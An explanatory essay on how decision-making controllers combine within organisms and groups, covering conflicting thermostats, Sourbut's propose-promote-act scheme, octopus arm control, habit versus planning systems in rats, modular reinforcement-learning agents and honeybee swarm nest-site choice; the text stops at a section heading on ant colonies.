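# One agent or several: how controllers combine within organisms and across groups of artificial agents

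## Controllers, deliberation and the choice of unit

A controller is any process that takes in information and selects actions that steer some outcome. Thermostats, reflexes, people, committees and computer programs all qualify. One body can contain several controllers, and several bodies can share a single decision process, so anyone who wants to explain or improve such a system has to decide what counts as one decision maker. Their unit of analysis is whatever they choose, which may be a body, a part of a body, a group or a procedure.

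Two thermostats in one house can work against each other. Suppose the owner sets one, which runs the furnace, to 72°F and the other, which runs the air conditioner, to 68°F. The furnace runs whenever the air is below 72°F and the air conditioner runs whenever it is above 68°F, so at 70°F both run. If the furnace supplies 10 kilowatts of heat, the air conditioner removes 7, and the house loses another 3 through its walls on a cool day, the temperature stays at 70°F and neither machine switches off. The furnace alone could hold the same temperature by running three-tenths of the time.

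A technician who tests the two thermostats separately will find that both work, but the person who pays the bills is paying for the whole house, which wastes most of the energy it uses.

Building engineers have rules against this fault. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2024), in guidance for small buildings, repeats the recommendation of the American energy standard ASHRAE 90.1 that heating and cooling settings stay at least 5°F apart, and warns that with too small a gap a unit could cycle between heating and cooling. In larger buildings the conflict can arise between central equipment and the rooms it serves. The *Building Re-Tuning Training Guide* from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) gives the example of a central unit that sends out air so cold that individual zones have to reheat it. Washington State's energy code treated some neighbouring zones as a single unit.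 The Washington State Legislature's *Section C403.2.4.1—Thermostatic controls*, in force until July 2020, barred controls from allowing simultaneous heating and cooling, both within a zone and across neighbouring zones joined by an opening larger than 10 percent of the floor area of either.

### Policies, utility functions, algorithms and instances

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every input a controller may receive. The furnace thermostat's policy is to run the furnace when the temperature is below 72°F and otherwise leave it off. A policy does not specify how the controller arrives at an action.

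A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent can be described as maximising. Where outcomes are uncertain, the usual rule is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, and to add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The agent then takes the action a with the highest total. The furnace thermostat doesn't compute these totals, but its behaviour fits a utility function that falls as the air moves away from 72°F. The other thermostat's behaviour fits one that falls as the air moves away from 68°F. The owner's utility function has terms for both comfort and energy. Neither thermostat's function has an energy term, so a description of the two thermostats alone leaves out the waste.

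An algorithm is an abstract procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and an instance is one physical run of it, with its own inputs. Two neighbours who buy the same model of thermostat own two instances of one algorithm. A broken sensor affects only one instance, while a mistake in the procedure affects both. The thermostats will also respond alike whenever their settings and readings match, which becomes important when the copies are more sophisticated decision makers.

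### Propose, promote, act

Sourbut's *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022) begins a series of essays meant to make the behaviour of goal-directed systems easier to predict, especially in conditions where nobody has yet observed them. He argues that everyday language merges several separable traits because people mostly deal with other people, in whom those traits nearly always occur together. He therefore avoids the word "agent" and prefers "actor" or "controller". A reader, Richard Kennaway, replied with a definition close to control engineering, in which an entity has a goal if it observes the world and varies its actions to bring those observations to certain values. A thermostat meets this definition, so the definition cannot distinguish it from a person who deliberates about the heating.

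Sourbut's scheme can separate them. He defined it in an essay of 27 June 2022 and applied it to a wide range of cases in a companion, *Deliberation Everywhere*. It divides a single moment of decision into steps:

1. Propose: from the current state of things, the process generates one or more candidate options.
2. Promote: the process raises or lowers each candidate by some criterion, often by giving it a number.
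3. Act: the process turns the weighted candidates into activity in the world.

Deliberation here means control in which a process proposes several options, weighs them against each other and then acts. A more capable thermostat, one that runs both the furnace and the air conditioner, can do this. At 70°F it generates three options: heat, cool or do nothing. It predicts the temperature an hour ahead under each, then scores each option by subtracting a penalty for every degree the prediction is from 70°F and another for energy use. Heating scores −4, cooling −5 and doing nothing −1, so the thermostat does nothing.

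A system can act without choosing a single option. A parliament that votes on a motion usually settles on one option and drops the rest, but other processes shift weight among many options and leave most of them with some. Choosing one outright is the extreme case, in which every other option gets a weight of zero.

A mechanism reacts when there is only one candidate. There is nothing to compare, so the promoting step is idle and the input leads straight to the action. The two thermostats in the wasteful house react, as does a Venus flytrap when it snaps shut. Reactions can still add up to control if each one leaves the mechanism intact and ready to act again. Rusting changes the iron, so it does not sustain itself as a controller would, whereas a catalyst is unchanged by its reaction and can repeat it. A thermostat also stays intact, and its repeated reactions hold a room at a temperature.

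The division produces one result that most readers will not expect. *Deliberation Everywhere* puts natural selection among the deliberators and a step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, among the reactions. Gradient descent adjusts a set of numbers θ so as to lower a score L(θ) that measures error. At each step it computes the slope of the score at the current point and moves a short way downhill:

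θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the slope and η is the step size. If the score is θ², the current value of θ is 3 and the step size is 0.1, then the slope is 6 and the new value is 2.4. The formula gives exactly one proposal, and the procedure applies it.

A selection process starting from the same 3 instead produces offspring with small random changes, say 2.7, 3.2 and 3.4, whose scores are 7.29, 10.24 and 11.56. The lowest score is the best, so 2.7 leaves the most descendants. Mutation proposes the candidates, and differences in survival and reproduction promote some over others. In nature, weighing the candidates and acting on the result are the same event, because being fitter just means becoming more common on average. There are still several candidates, though, and the outcome depends on how they compare.

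Deliberating does not in itself make a controller perform better. Gradient descent gets from 3 to 2.4 with one calculation because its single proposal is good. Natural selection proposes almost blindly and makes up for this with enormous numbers of trials. Sourbut makes the same point with plants. Moss spreads up a tree by growing in no particular direction. A climbing plant reaches the top far sooner, though it searches the same few dimensions of space, because its tendrils tend upward, seek light and seldom double back. He thinks discussions of decision making focus too much on how well a system judges its options and too little on how good those options are.

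Whether a process counts as a reaction can also depend on how closely one looks. Some training procedures try several step sizes and keep the best, which is a small amount of deliberation. A loop around the single step usually chooses between taking another step and stopping. Sourbut also suggests that the right kind of selection, in infinitely small increments, adds up to gradient descent. *Optimisation* divides processes differently, into selective and predictive optimisers. It classes gradient descent on Atari games as selective, along with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, and classes a program that searches the possible moves in Connect Four as predictive. Predictive optimisers pursue a goal within some model of the world, and neither evolution nor a gradient step has such a model. The two classifications are compatible, since the first depends on whether a process compares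 options and the second depends, roughly, on whether it looks ahead. Someone who says that a system "deliberates" could mean either, so it helps to ask which.

### One body with many controllers, one deliberation with many bodies

Two claims follow from the scheme about how many controllers an organism or group contains. *Deliberation Everywhere* states the first directly: "a single organism will be found to consist of many reactive and deliberative systems." As evidence, it cites the heat-sensitive protein machinery found in every lineage of cellular life and the workings of organs. It words the converse claim more loosely: "Various deliberative systems comprise interactions between multiple deliberators." The essay that defined the scheme says that what people regard as one organism generally contains several controllers, that several organisms together may make up one controller, and that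 the same goes for artificial actors.

Ant colonies are the main example of many bodies carrying out one deliberation. When a colony forages, workers take different paths, which are the proposals. Each worker's response to the food it finds is a rough evaluation. The workers' scent trails and touches then draw others toward good finds and away from poor ones, until dense lines of ants are carrying home the best and most plentiful food. All three steps take place, but no individual ant needs to compare paths, because the comparison results from how many ants end up following each one.

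Arbitrage means buying a good in one market and selling it at a higher price in another, which pushes the two prices together. The traders may think hard about every deal, but the price change is still a reaction, because the process as a whole moves in one direction without any comparison of alternatives. So an observer cannot infer deliberation in the group from deliberation in its members, or vice versa.

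Neither of these claims rests on an experiment, and Sourbut calls his definitions tentative. He describes his knowledge of machine learning as professional, of biology as amateur, and of markets and parliaments as rough. The claim about single organisms is almost unavoidably true, because the bar for a reaction is so low that even a rock meets it. It is informative only where an organism's parts can work against each other or fail separately. The claim about groups requires more, because the members must do the proposing, promoting and acting between them. It is also easier to get wrong, because an observer can describe almost any crowd as though it were deliberating.

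### Why the algorithm and not the body

For Sourbut, the unit to analyse is the algorithm. The body is the natural unit for people because a human body normally has one mouth, one bank account and one set of plans, and lasts for decades. The ants and traders he discusses lack this neat correspondence.

The boundary around a body is also less firm than standard theory assumes. Game theory and decision theory usually separate an agent from its environment by a boundary that information crosses inward and actions cross outward. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* lists what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it acts on: it has no fixed channels for input and output, it can alter itself by accident, and it may contain parts that optimise for different things. Sourbut's series uses an even smaller unit in *You Only Get One Shot*, the "actor-moment", which takes one action before it becomes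 part of history. A person's week is then a long chain of deciders, each of which shapes the next. He offers this as an aid to intuition and warns that it leaves things out. He adds that the ordinary boundary works well for most animals because evolution favoured creatures that hold together and last.

*Deliberation Everywhere* raises an obvious objection to all of this: assigning an algorithm to an ant colony hides the detail of every moving part, and somebody has to choose what to hide. Sourbut accepts that the choice is partly subjective, but argues that only some choices allow predictions. If the colony were on the surface of the sun, neither the food-searching algorithm nor the word "ant" would describe anything. In another garden, an observer could still use the algorithm to predict roughly what would happen if she left food in one corner or moved some of the workers to another.

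That defence seems right, but it implies that the wasteful house does not deliberate as a whole, because nothing in it compares heating with cooling. Under the scheme, the house contains only two reactions, joined by the air they share. The owner uses "the house" as a unit for judging results, but the house doesn't decide anything. People often confuse a unit for judging results with a unit that makes decisions when they call a group an agent.

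### Three questions for each case

The cases that follow range from animals to fleets of AI agents. Each one can be described as one agent or as several, and the same questions apply to all of them:

1. Which description better predicts what the system will do?
2. Do the descriptions recommend different actions, and to whom?
3. What can the parts achieve together, and does that depend on how they are joined?

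We can predict the house's behaviour better by modelling it as two controllers than as one agent. A single agent that wanted 70°F at low cost would switch off the air conditioner, but the air conditioner never switches off.

Treating the house as a single unit leads to better recommendations than treating its furnace and air conditioner separately. Suppose both are running and an occupant feels cold. An occupant who considers only the furnace will raise its thermostat from 72°F to 75°F, which has no effect because the furnace is already running continuously. Considering the whole house would lead the occupant to raise the cooling setting to 77°F instead. The air conditioner then stops, the rooms warm to 72°F and the energy bill falls.

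After that change, the two thermostats do about as well, without exchanging signals, as one device controlling both machines would, because the person who chose a sensible gap coordinated them in advance.

Measuring what a controller achieves also requires a choice of unit. To estimate how much energy better control could save, researchers sometimes install it in a few zones of a large building and report the savings in those zones. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) mathematically analyse the error this causes in buildings whose thermal behaviour is linear. If the new controller keeps its rooms cooler in winter, heat flows in from neighbouring rooms, whose heaters use more energy to replace it. The saving measured in the controlled rooms is therefore larger than the saving for the whole building.

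## An animal with several controllers

The owner of the wasteful house could end the conflict between its thermostats by moving their settings apart, but an animal's controllers have no owner to adjust them. Huang and Bechtel (2020) note in *A Phylogenetic Perspective on Distributed Decision-Making Mechanisms* that a biological controller either gets its settings from evolution and development or has them imposed by another controller in the same body. Any coordination among the controllers has to come from those sources.

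### Controllers with nobody in charge

Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, distinguish an organism's production mechanisms from its control mechanisms. Production mechanisms build proteins, extract energy and move the body. Control mechanisms measure conditions inside or outside the organism and change when, or how fast, the production mechanisms run. Bechtel and Bich argue that the controllers in living things typically form a heterarchy, in which several controllers can regulate the same process without a higher controller directing them all, unlike an army, where each officer answers to a higher one and a general commands them all.

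One of these controllers can be quite elaborate on its own. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims with five to ten rotating filaments called flagella. When all their motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward. If one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then swims off in a random direction. Five types of receptor respond to different chemicals, including amino acids, sugars and oxygen, and all of them act through one chain of reactions that ends in a protein called CheY. When CheY carries a phosphate group, it binds to a motor and makes the motor turn clockwise.

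A strong signal also makes the receptors less sensitive a moment later, so the cell responds to changes in concentration instead of absolute levels. When food is becoming more plentiful, the motors turn counterclockwise for longer and the bacterium travels further before it tumbles.

Bechtel and Bich count this whole pathway as one control mechanism, even though it has five types of sensor. Each tumble is a reaction, but over many tumbles the bacterium tries random directions and travels further in the good ones, which resembles the proposing and promoting in Sourbut's scheme.

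The switching on and off of genes is an example of several controllers acting on one process. The cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* has a clock made of three proteins that completes a chemical cycle about once a day. The clock acts through another protein to raise the activity of roughly 170 genes at certain times of day and lower that of others. The cell has no light receptors, but the chemical changes caused when photosynthesis stops at dusk reset the clock. In constant light, successive generations kept up the daily rhythm for two weeks, the longest period measured. Gene activity also depends on other mechanisms that respond to nutrients and toxins and that the clock does not control, so a biologist could not reliably predict which genes would be active from the clock's time alone.

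Bechtel and Bich think evolution should tend to produce this arrangement. They compare it to a programmer who patches a working program instead of rewriting it, because a small local change is less likely to break something else. Similarly, adding a biological controller that affects one process is safer than reorganising all the existing ones.

They use the word "decision" to cover more than deliberation. They say that an enzyme makes a decision when a molecule binds to one part of it and changes how fast another part works. In Sourbut's scheme, that enzyme reacts. Their evidence therefore establishes that control is spread throughout organisms, but not how much of that control involves comparing options.

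The medicinal leech comes closer to deliberating in several places at once. It has 21 clusters of about 400 neurons each between its head and tail, and Huang and Bechtel describe how each cluster selects between swimming and crawling. Different clusters can select different movements, but connections between them bring them into agreement. Other controllers also influence the selection by releasing serotonin, which makes swimming more likely, and dopamine, which makes crawling more likely.

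### What an octopus arm does without the brain

An octopus arm can bend at any point and in any direction, so a brain that specified the position of every part would have an enormous amount to calculate. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues tested how much of this work the arm does itself. They severed the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm mechanically or electrically. The arm extended in a movement almost identical to a normal reach.

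In a normal reach, a bend travels along the arm and carries it toward the target. According to *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, the brain has to control only three or four variables. Two set the direction of the arm's base, one governs the travelling bend, and there may be another for straightening and lengthening the arm. The arm's nerves and muscles control the rest of the movement.

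Several behaviours besides reaching survive the separation. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* lists probing, gripping with the suckers and recoiling from harmful stimuli. The brain's control over the arms is coarse. When researchers stimulated the highest movement centres of the octopus brain, several arms made the same movement, and according to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* the researchers could not move one chosen arm. The brain may therefore send a general command that several arms carry out according to local conditions.

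The severed arm contains a program for reaching, but the experimenters decided when it would run. Sumbre's result therefore does not show that an arm chooses its own goals, and in an intact octopus the brain seems to select the behaviour. Mammals and other vertebrates also control some movements locally. Circuits in the spinal cord can produce the rhythm of walking, or pull a limb away from danger, with little involvement from the brain. An observer can treat an octopus as one agent when predicting where it will go, but needs to treat an arm as a separate controller when predicting what it will do after its nerves are injured.

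### Habits and plans

Mammals also seem to have more than one way of choosing the same action. Researchers commonly distinguish a habit system ("model-free" in machine learning) from a planning system ("model-based").

The habit system stores a number for each action in each situation, which estimates how much reward the action brings. After each attempt it moves the number toward the reward received. In the simplest case, where the reward arrives at once, the update is:

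Q_new = Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value, r is the reward and α is the speed of learning. The difference r − Q is the prediction error. If the stored value is 4, the reward is 6 and α is 0.1, the new value is 4.2. The stored value does not indicate whether the reward was food, water or warmth.

The planner stores a model of the world, including which outcomes tend to follow each action, and what each outcome is currently worth. When the animal faces a choice, the planner uses both to calculate the expected utility of each action. This takes more computation, but the planner can use new information immediately. If a food becomes worthless, the planned value of getting it drops, while the habit system's stored value stays the same until the animal takes the action again and experiences the result.

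Psychologists use this difference to tell the systems apart. In a reward devaluation experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive while the lever is absent, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses. They deliver no food during this test, because the rat could otherwise learn from new experience that pressing is no longer worthwhile. A rat that plans should press less from the start, while a rat that relies on habit should keep pressing.

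In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) found that rats with moderate training pressed a lever less for food they no longer wanted, but heavily trained rats kept pressing. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, Killcross and Coutureau (2003) separated these two patterns by damaging different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex kept pressing for unwanted food even after brief training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex still pressed less after extensive training.

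The effect of long training has been harder to find in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reported five experiments in which extra training failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. The evidence for a gradual shift from planning to habit is therefore much stronger in rats than in people.

### Which system gets to decide

If both systems can move the same paw, the animal needs a rule, called arbitration, to settle which action it takes. In *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain about the value of an action.

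Their proposal explains why training matters. A planner makes good use of a small amount of experience, because one observation can inform many choices. But looking several steps ahead introduces errors, since a brain can't examine every future precisely. The habit system avoids that calculation, though it needs many repetitions before its stored values become reliable. Early in training, the planner's estimates are less uncertain than the habit system's, but enough practice reverses this.

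The model also explains why heavily trained rats can remain sensitive to devaluation in the last action before eating, such as going to the food tray, even when they keep pressing the lever. The planner only has to look a short way ahead at that point, so its estimate is more reliable.

Later brain imaging supports the idea that people track reliability. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Learning*, scanned people during a task that favoured planning at some times and habit at others. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal and frontopolar cortex tracked how reliable each system was and how their reliability compared. Ding, in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, applied a reliability-based model to people with strong obsessive-compulsive tendencies, whose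 choices leaned toward habit. Ding attributed this to unusually strong encoding of the planner's reward prediction errors in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with monitoring errors. In such a model, larger apparent errors would make the planner seem less reliable and give habits more control.

A brain region that compares two systems need not contradict Bechtel and Bich's claim that no single controller runs the whole organism, because their account allows for local hierarchies. The region can choose between habits and plans without also controlling the gut or the spinal cord.

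A more serious difficulty is that the two systems may not be fully separate. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of learning, although many researchers had associated these signals with the habit system. The planner may even train the habit system. Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, describe Dyna, an algorithm in which a model replays past experience and the habit system learns from the replay. After devaluation, a rat that learned this way could lower the stored value of pressing a lever without touching the lever. If the rat then stopped pressing, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the planner was in control.

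### One animal, two rules, two choices

The choice of arbitration rule matters even when both systems stay the same. Suppose an animal can go left (L) or right (R). The habit system estimates the value of L at 4, with a variance of 1, and the planner estimates it at 10, with a variance of 4. A larger variance means a less certain estimate. Both systems value R at 5.

If the more certain system decides, the habit system's estimate of 4 counts for L. R is worth 5, so the animal goes right.

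Another reasonable rule averages the estimates and gives each a weight equal to one divided by its variance. The habit system gets a weight of 1 and the planner gets a weight of ¼:

Value of L = (1 × 4 + ¼ × 10) / (1 + ¼) = 6.5 / 1.25 = 5.2

R is still worth 5 because both systems agree about it. The animal now goes left, though neither system has learned anything new.

Whether the two rules disagree depends on how uncertain the planner is. If its variance is below 1, the planner is the more certain system and both rules select L. If its variance is above 5, its high estimate gets so little weight that both rules select R. Between 1 and 5, the rules select different actions. Even someone who knew everything about both systems could not predict the animal's choice in that range without knowing how it combines them, so the arbitration rule is part of the animal's decision algorithm.

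The best arbitration rule depends on how the two systems learned. Averaging uses the information from both, and if their errors are independent, it gives an estimate with a variance of 0.8, slightly better than the habit system's 1. But independence is doubtful if the planner has been training the habit system, since a mistake in the planner's model would then affect both. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.125, the most precise weighted average puts L at exactly 5, and with any higher correlation it favours R.

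Arbitration can also depend on history. Humphrys, in *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, imagines a creature made of several subagents, meaning parts that can themselves be described as agents. Each has its own rewards and could run the body alone. Each suggests an action with a numerical weight, and the creature performs the one with the highest weight. In one version, a subagent learns its weight from how much reward it loses when another is in control.

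Take a creature with separate subagents for eating, hiding and drinking, and suppose their losses in a certain place are as follows.

| Subagent in control | Loss for eating | Loss for hiding | Loss for drinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eating | – | 1 | 4 |
| Hiding | 5 | – | 2 |
| Drinking | 3 | 6 | – |

All weights start at zero. If eating begins in control, drinking loses 4 and takes over with a weight of 4. Hiding then loses 6 and takes over with a weight of 6. Eating loses only 5 under hiding, so hiding stays in control. But if hiding begins in control, eating loses 5 and takes over with a weight of 5. The others lose at most 4 under eating, so the creature keeps eating. Two creatures with identical needs can settle on different behaviour in the same place because different controllers were in control at the start.

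Humphrys proposes this as a design that could plausibly develop in an animal, and does not claim to have found it in one. Still, the design shows that a list of an animal's drives, even with exact numbers, may not be enough to predict its behaviour.

### One learner or a learner for each need

Separate controllers might be an advantage, or just an inconvenience that evolution never removed. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested for an advantage by comparing one artificial learner that handled all four needs with a set of four learners that each handled one.

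Both agents moved one step at a time on a grid with four resources. They could see the resources in nearby squares and the current level of each internal need. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. It fell by 0.004 per step and rose when the agent reached a square containing the matching resource. The resources never ran out, but if an agent stayed at one, its other levels fell. Training lasted 30,000 steps without a restart, so the agents had to learn while their levels were falling.

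The single learner received a reward whenever it reduced its total drive, which Dulberg and colleagues defined as:

D = √(Σ |target_i − level_i|⁴)

If the agent is 2 units short of water and has no other needs, its drive is 4. Reducing the shortage to 1 unit lowers the drive to 1 and earns a reward of 3. In the modular agent, each learner applied the same formula to its own need alone. Each learner estimated the value of all four possible moves, and the agent added up the estimates for each move and usually took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the modular one did not have a larger network overall. The researchers chose the settings that worked best for the single learner and used them for both agents.

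The agents differed most clearly in how much random exploration they needed. Learning programs often begin by moving at random so that they don't settle too early on a poor strategy. Dulberg's group varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with longer exploration, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners after only 1 step of it.

Their explanation is that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. When hunger determines the route, the agent visits places that the learner responsible for water would not have chosen. That learner can learn from these visits without the agent having to wander at random.

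They also tested how the agents coped with a sudden change. Halfway through training, they fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had encountered. Across 50 runs of each design, the modular agent kept its other three levels stable on average. The single learner's other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may partly explain this second result. Once fixed, the level stays 15 units from its target, which adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum under the single learner's square root. Before the change, correcting a one-unit shortage of water with all other needs satisfied gave the single learner a reward of 1. Afterwards, the same correction gives √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, while the modular agent's water learner still receives the full reward. A useful comparison would be a single learner that computes the four drives separately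 and then adds them, because its reward for water would also stay at 1.

Dulberg's group extended the work to a variety of environments and numbers of needs in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The modular agents again adapted better to change, and they still coped as the number of needs grew. The researchers attributed this to built-in exploration and a more efficient representation of the problem, since each learner can concentrate on what affects its own need.

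Later papers have mostly discussed the finding without testing it directly, and there seems to be no independent replication. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, presents it as an extension of earlier models in which one learner handles all of an animal's needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) accepts that the modular design can regulate several needs, but uses a single learner for its own agent.

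Dopamine neurons are thought to signal prediction errors. *Reward Bases* reanalysed recordings of 19 of these neurons from a monkey that received juice or banana. The responses of 7 neurons depended on the type of reward as well as its value, which a single shared error signal would not predict. However, most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, so the recordings do not fit a strict division into food neurons and drink neurons. The results are only preliminary support for separate learning because they come from 19 neurons in one monkey.

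### What the single maximiser leaves out

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends a more unified picture, in which people compare very different goods on one scale of value. Some of the evidence comes from brain imaging, which shows that activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and many other things. Sripada also argues that separate rules for trading every good against every other would quickly become unmanageable. This view allows for several systems, because a common scale could settle the competition between them.

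The examples above partly support this. Averaging a habit's estimate with a planner's makes sense only if both use the same units. Dulberg's modular agent learns values for each need separately, but it also relies on a common scale when it adds those values to choose an action. Doubling the rewards for water would therefore give thirst more influence over every move.

The separate controllers still matter even if their values share a common scale. Sripada distinguishes value as a mechanism in the brain from utility as a mathematical summary of someone's preferences. An economist can nearly always find some utility function that fits an animal's past choices. For the heavily trained rat, the function would have to assign a positive value to pressing the lever and none to the food. That would describe the presses, but it would not explain why the value of pressing outlasts that of the food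 only after long training, or why damage to the infralimbic cortex prevents this. An account with two systems and an arbitration rule can explain both.

The two descriptions also suggest different ways to stop the rat from pressing the lever. If the rat is a single maximiser, making the food unpleasant should be enough. If a habit is in control, the rat has to press the lever and experience the poor result, probably many times, before the stored value of pressing falls.

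## A bee swarm that makes one choice

In a rat, habits and plans compete to control one body. A honeybee swarm has thousands of bodies but can move into only one home, because it has only one queen. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with their mother queen and cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest workers, the scouts, search the area for cavities, and the swarm then flies to one of them.

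### From many sites to one

A scout that finds a promising hollow tree returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, a repeated figure whose angle and length indicate the site's direction and distance. She repeats the figure more times for a better site. Other scouts follow her dance, inspect the tree for themselves, and dance for it too if they find it good.

A scout dances less after each trip to her site. *Consensus Building During Nest-Site Selection in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, 2003) puts the decline at about 15 dance circuits per trip. Suppose one scout begins with 90 circuits for a good site and another begins with 30 for a mediocre one. The first will dance 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits before she stops, and the second 30 + 15 = 45. The first scout's initial dance is three times as long as the second's, but her total is seven times as large. Support for a poor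 site can therefore disappear without any of its scouts learning of a better one.

The swarm commits to a site when enough scouts, called a quorum, gather there. Seeley and Visscher (2004) tested this in *Quorum Sensing During Nest-Site Selection by Honeybee Swarms* by offering swarms five identical nest boxes side by side instead of a single box. The dances all pointed to the same place, but the scouts spread out among the boxes, and the swarms took longer to prepare for flight. This suggests that scouts respond to the number of scouts at a nest site rather than to agreement among the dancers. Once they detect a quorum, they return to the cluster and make a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles.

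A bee swarm carries out all three steps of Sourbut's scheme. Scouts propose sites by finding them. Dancing, recruitment and a signal that stops rival dances promote some sites over others. Piping and flight are the action step. A single scout can find a site, judge it and detect a quorum, but no single bee assembles the full set of options, compares them or moves the swarm. Visscher and Camazine (1999) found in *Collective Decisions and Cognition in Bees* that swarms do not depend on scouts who have visited several sites and compared them. The process is deliberation because the swarm as a whole weighs the options, while a typical scout only reacts to the site she has seen.

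### Head butts between rivals

A foraging bee that has met danger at a food source discourages nestmates from dancing for it. She butts her head against a dancer and gives a brief vibration, called a stop signal. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but a dancer who receives several becomes more likely to stop dancing.

In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) looked for the same signal among scouts. They filmed 40 dancers in two swarms, and 23 of them received 109 stop signals. These 23 quit on average 36 seconds after the first signal. In three more swarms, the researchers recorded 525 signals over 109 dances and found them concentrated near the end of each dance. Long dances did not attract many signals midway through, as would be expected if signals and endings both simply became more likely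 over time. The inference that the signals caused the endings is still based on timing.

The main experiment tested who sends the signals to whom. On an island without natural nest cavities, the researchers gave each of two swarms a choice between two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, then recorded the head butts at the cluster.

| | Signals from scouts of the other box | Signals from scouts of the same box |
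|---|---:|---:|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213 | 24 |
| After the swarm had chosen | 185 | 210 |

While the scouts were still choosing between the boxes, they mostly silenced dancers for the other box. After the piping began, they silenced dancers for both boxes about equally, in proportion to the number of marked scouts. Seeley and colleagues think this later silencing helps keep all the scouts at the cluster, ready to guide the flight.

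Two other swarms had only one box available. During the choosing phase, 26 percent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 percent when there were two boxes. We would expect this difference if scouts use the signal against competitors. The sample is small, since only two swarms faced a choice and the same bee could signal many times. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis using the minimum number of different bees that could have sent the signals, and the pattern remained.

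### Groups of scouts and groups of neurons

Neuroscientists explain some simple choices, such as whether a pattern of dots is moving left or right, as a race between groups of neurons. Each group accumulates evidence for one option, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. In a model by Usher and McClelland (2001), the groups also inhibit each other. Without its random noise, the model is:

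dy₁/dt = I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂

dy₂/dt = I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁

Here y₁ and y₂ are the activity of the two groups, I₁ and I₂ are the incoming evidence, k is the rate at which activity leaks away and w is the strength of the inhibition between groups. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap between them:

d(y₁ − y₂)/dt = (I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)(y₁ − y₂)

If inhibition is stronger than leakage, any gap grows by itself, even when the evidence is equal.

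Seeley and colleagues built a similar model from the behaviour of individual scouts. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and U the share committed to neither. In simple form:

dA/dt = γU + ρAU − αA − σAB

dB/dt = γU + ρBU − αB − σAB

Uncommitted scouts discover each site at rate γ, and committed scouts recruit them at rate ρ. Scouts abandon a site of their own accord at rate α. The last term represents stop signals, which depend on scouts from the two groups meeting and have strength σ. Subtracting again gives:

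d(A − B)/dt = (ρU − α)(A − B)

The stop signals cancel out because they remove equal numbers of scouts from both groups. They matter indirectly, by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, from which the larger group recruits more than the smaller one. A lead grows whenever ρU is greater than α, so the swarm can break a tie only if enough scouts are uncommitted.

This example uses the illustrative values γ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and α = 0.2. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with about 42 percent of scouts committed to each site and 16 percent uncommitted. Because the uncommitted share is below α (20 percent), any lead shrinks and the tie persists. With σ = 0.5, an even split would leave 29 percent uncommitted, which is above α, so even a tiny accidental lead grows. The swarm ends with about 75 percent of scouts at one site and 5 percent at the other. The tie becomes unstable once σ exceeds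 0.125.

Scouts also need to direct their stop signals at dancers for rival sites. If they silenced every dancer they met, the larger group would lose more scouts to signals from its own members, and a tie between equal sites would persist however strong the signals were. In an earlier model, where scouts recruit directly from the opposing group, the tie also persists if scouts abandon their sites at even a low rate. A real swarm stuck in such a tie might never take off, or its scouts might try to lead it in two directions.

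When one site is sufficiently better than the other, the model swarm is expected to choose it. An observer could then predict the choice by treating the swarm as one agent that prefers good sites. That description does not explain how the swarm chooses between equal sites, or indicate that weakening the bees' head butts could leave thousands of them without a home.

### Colonies and single ants

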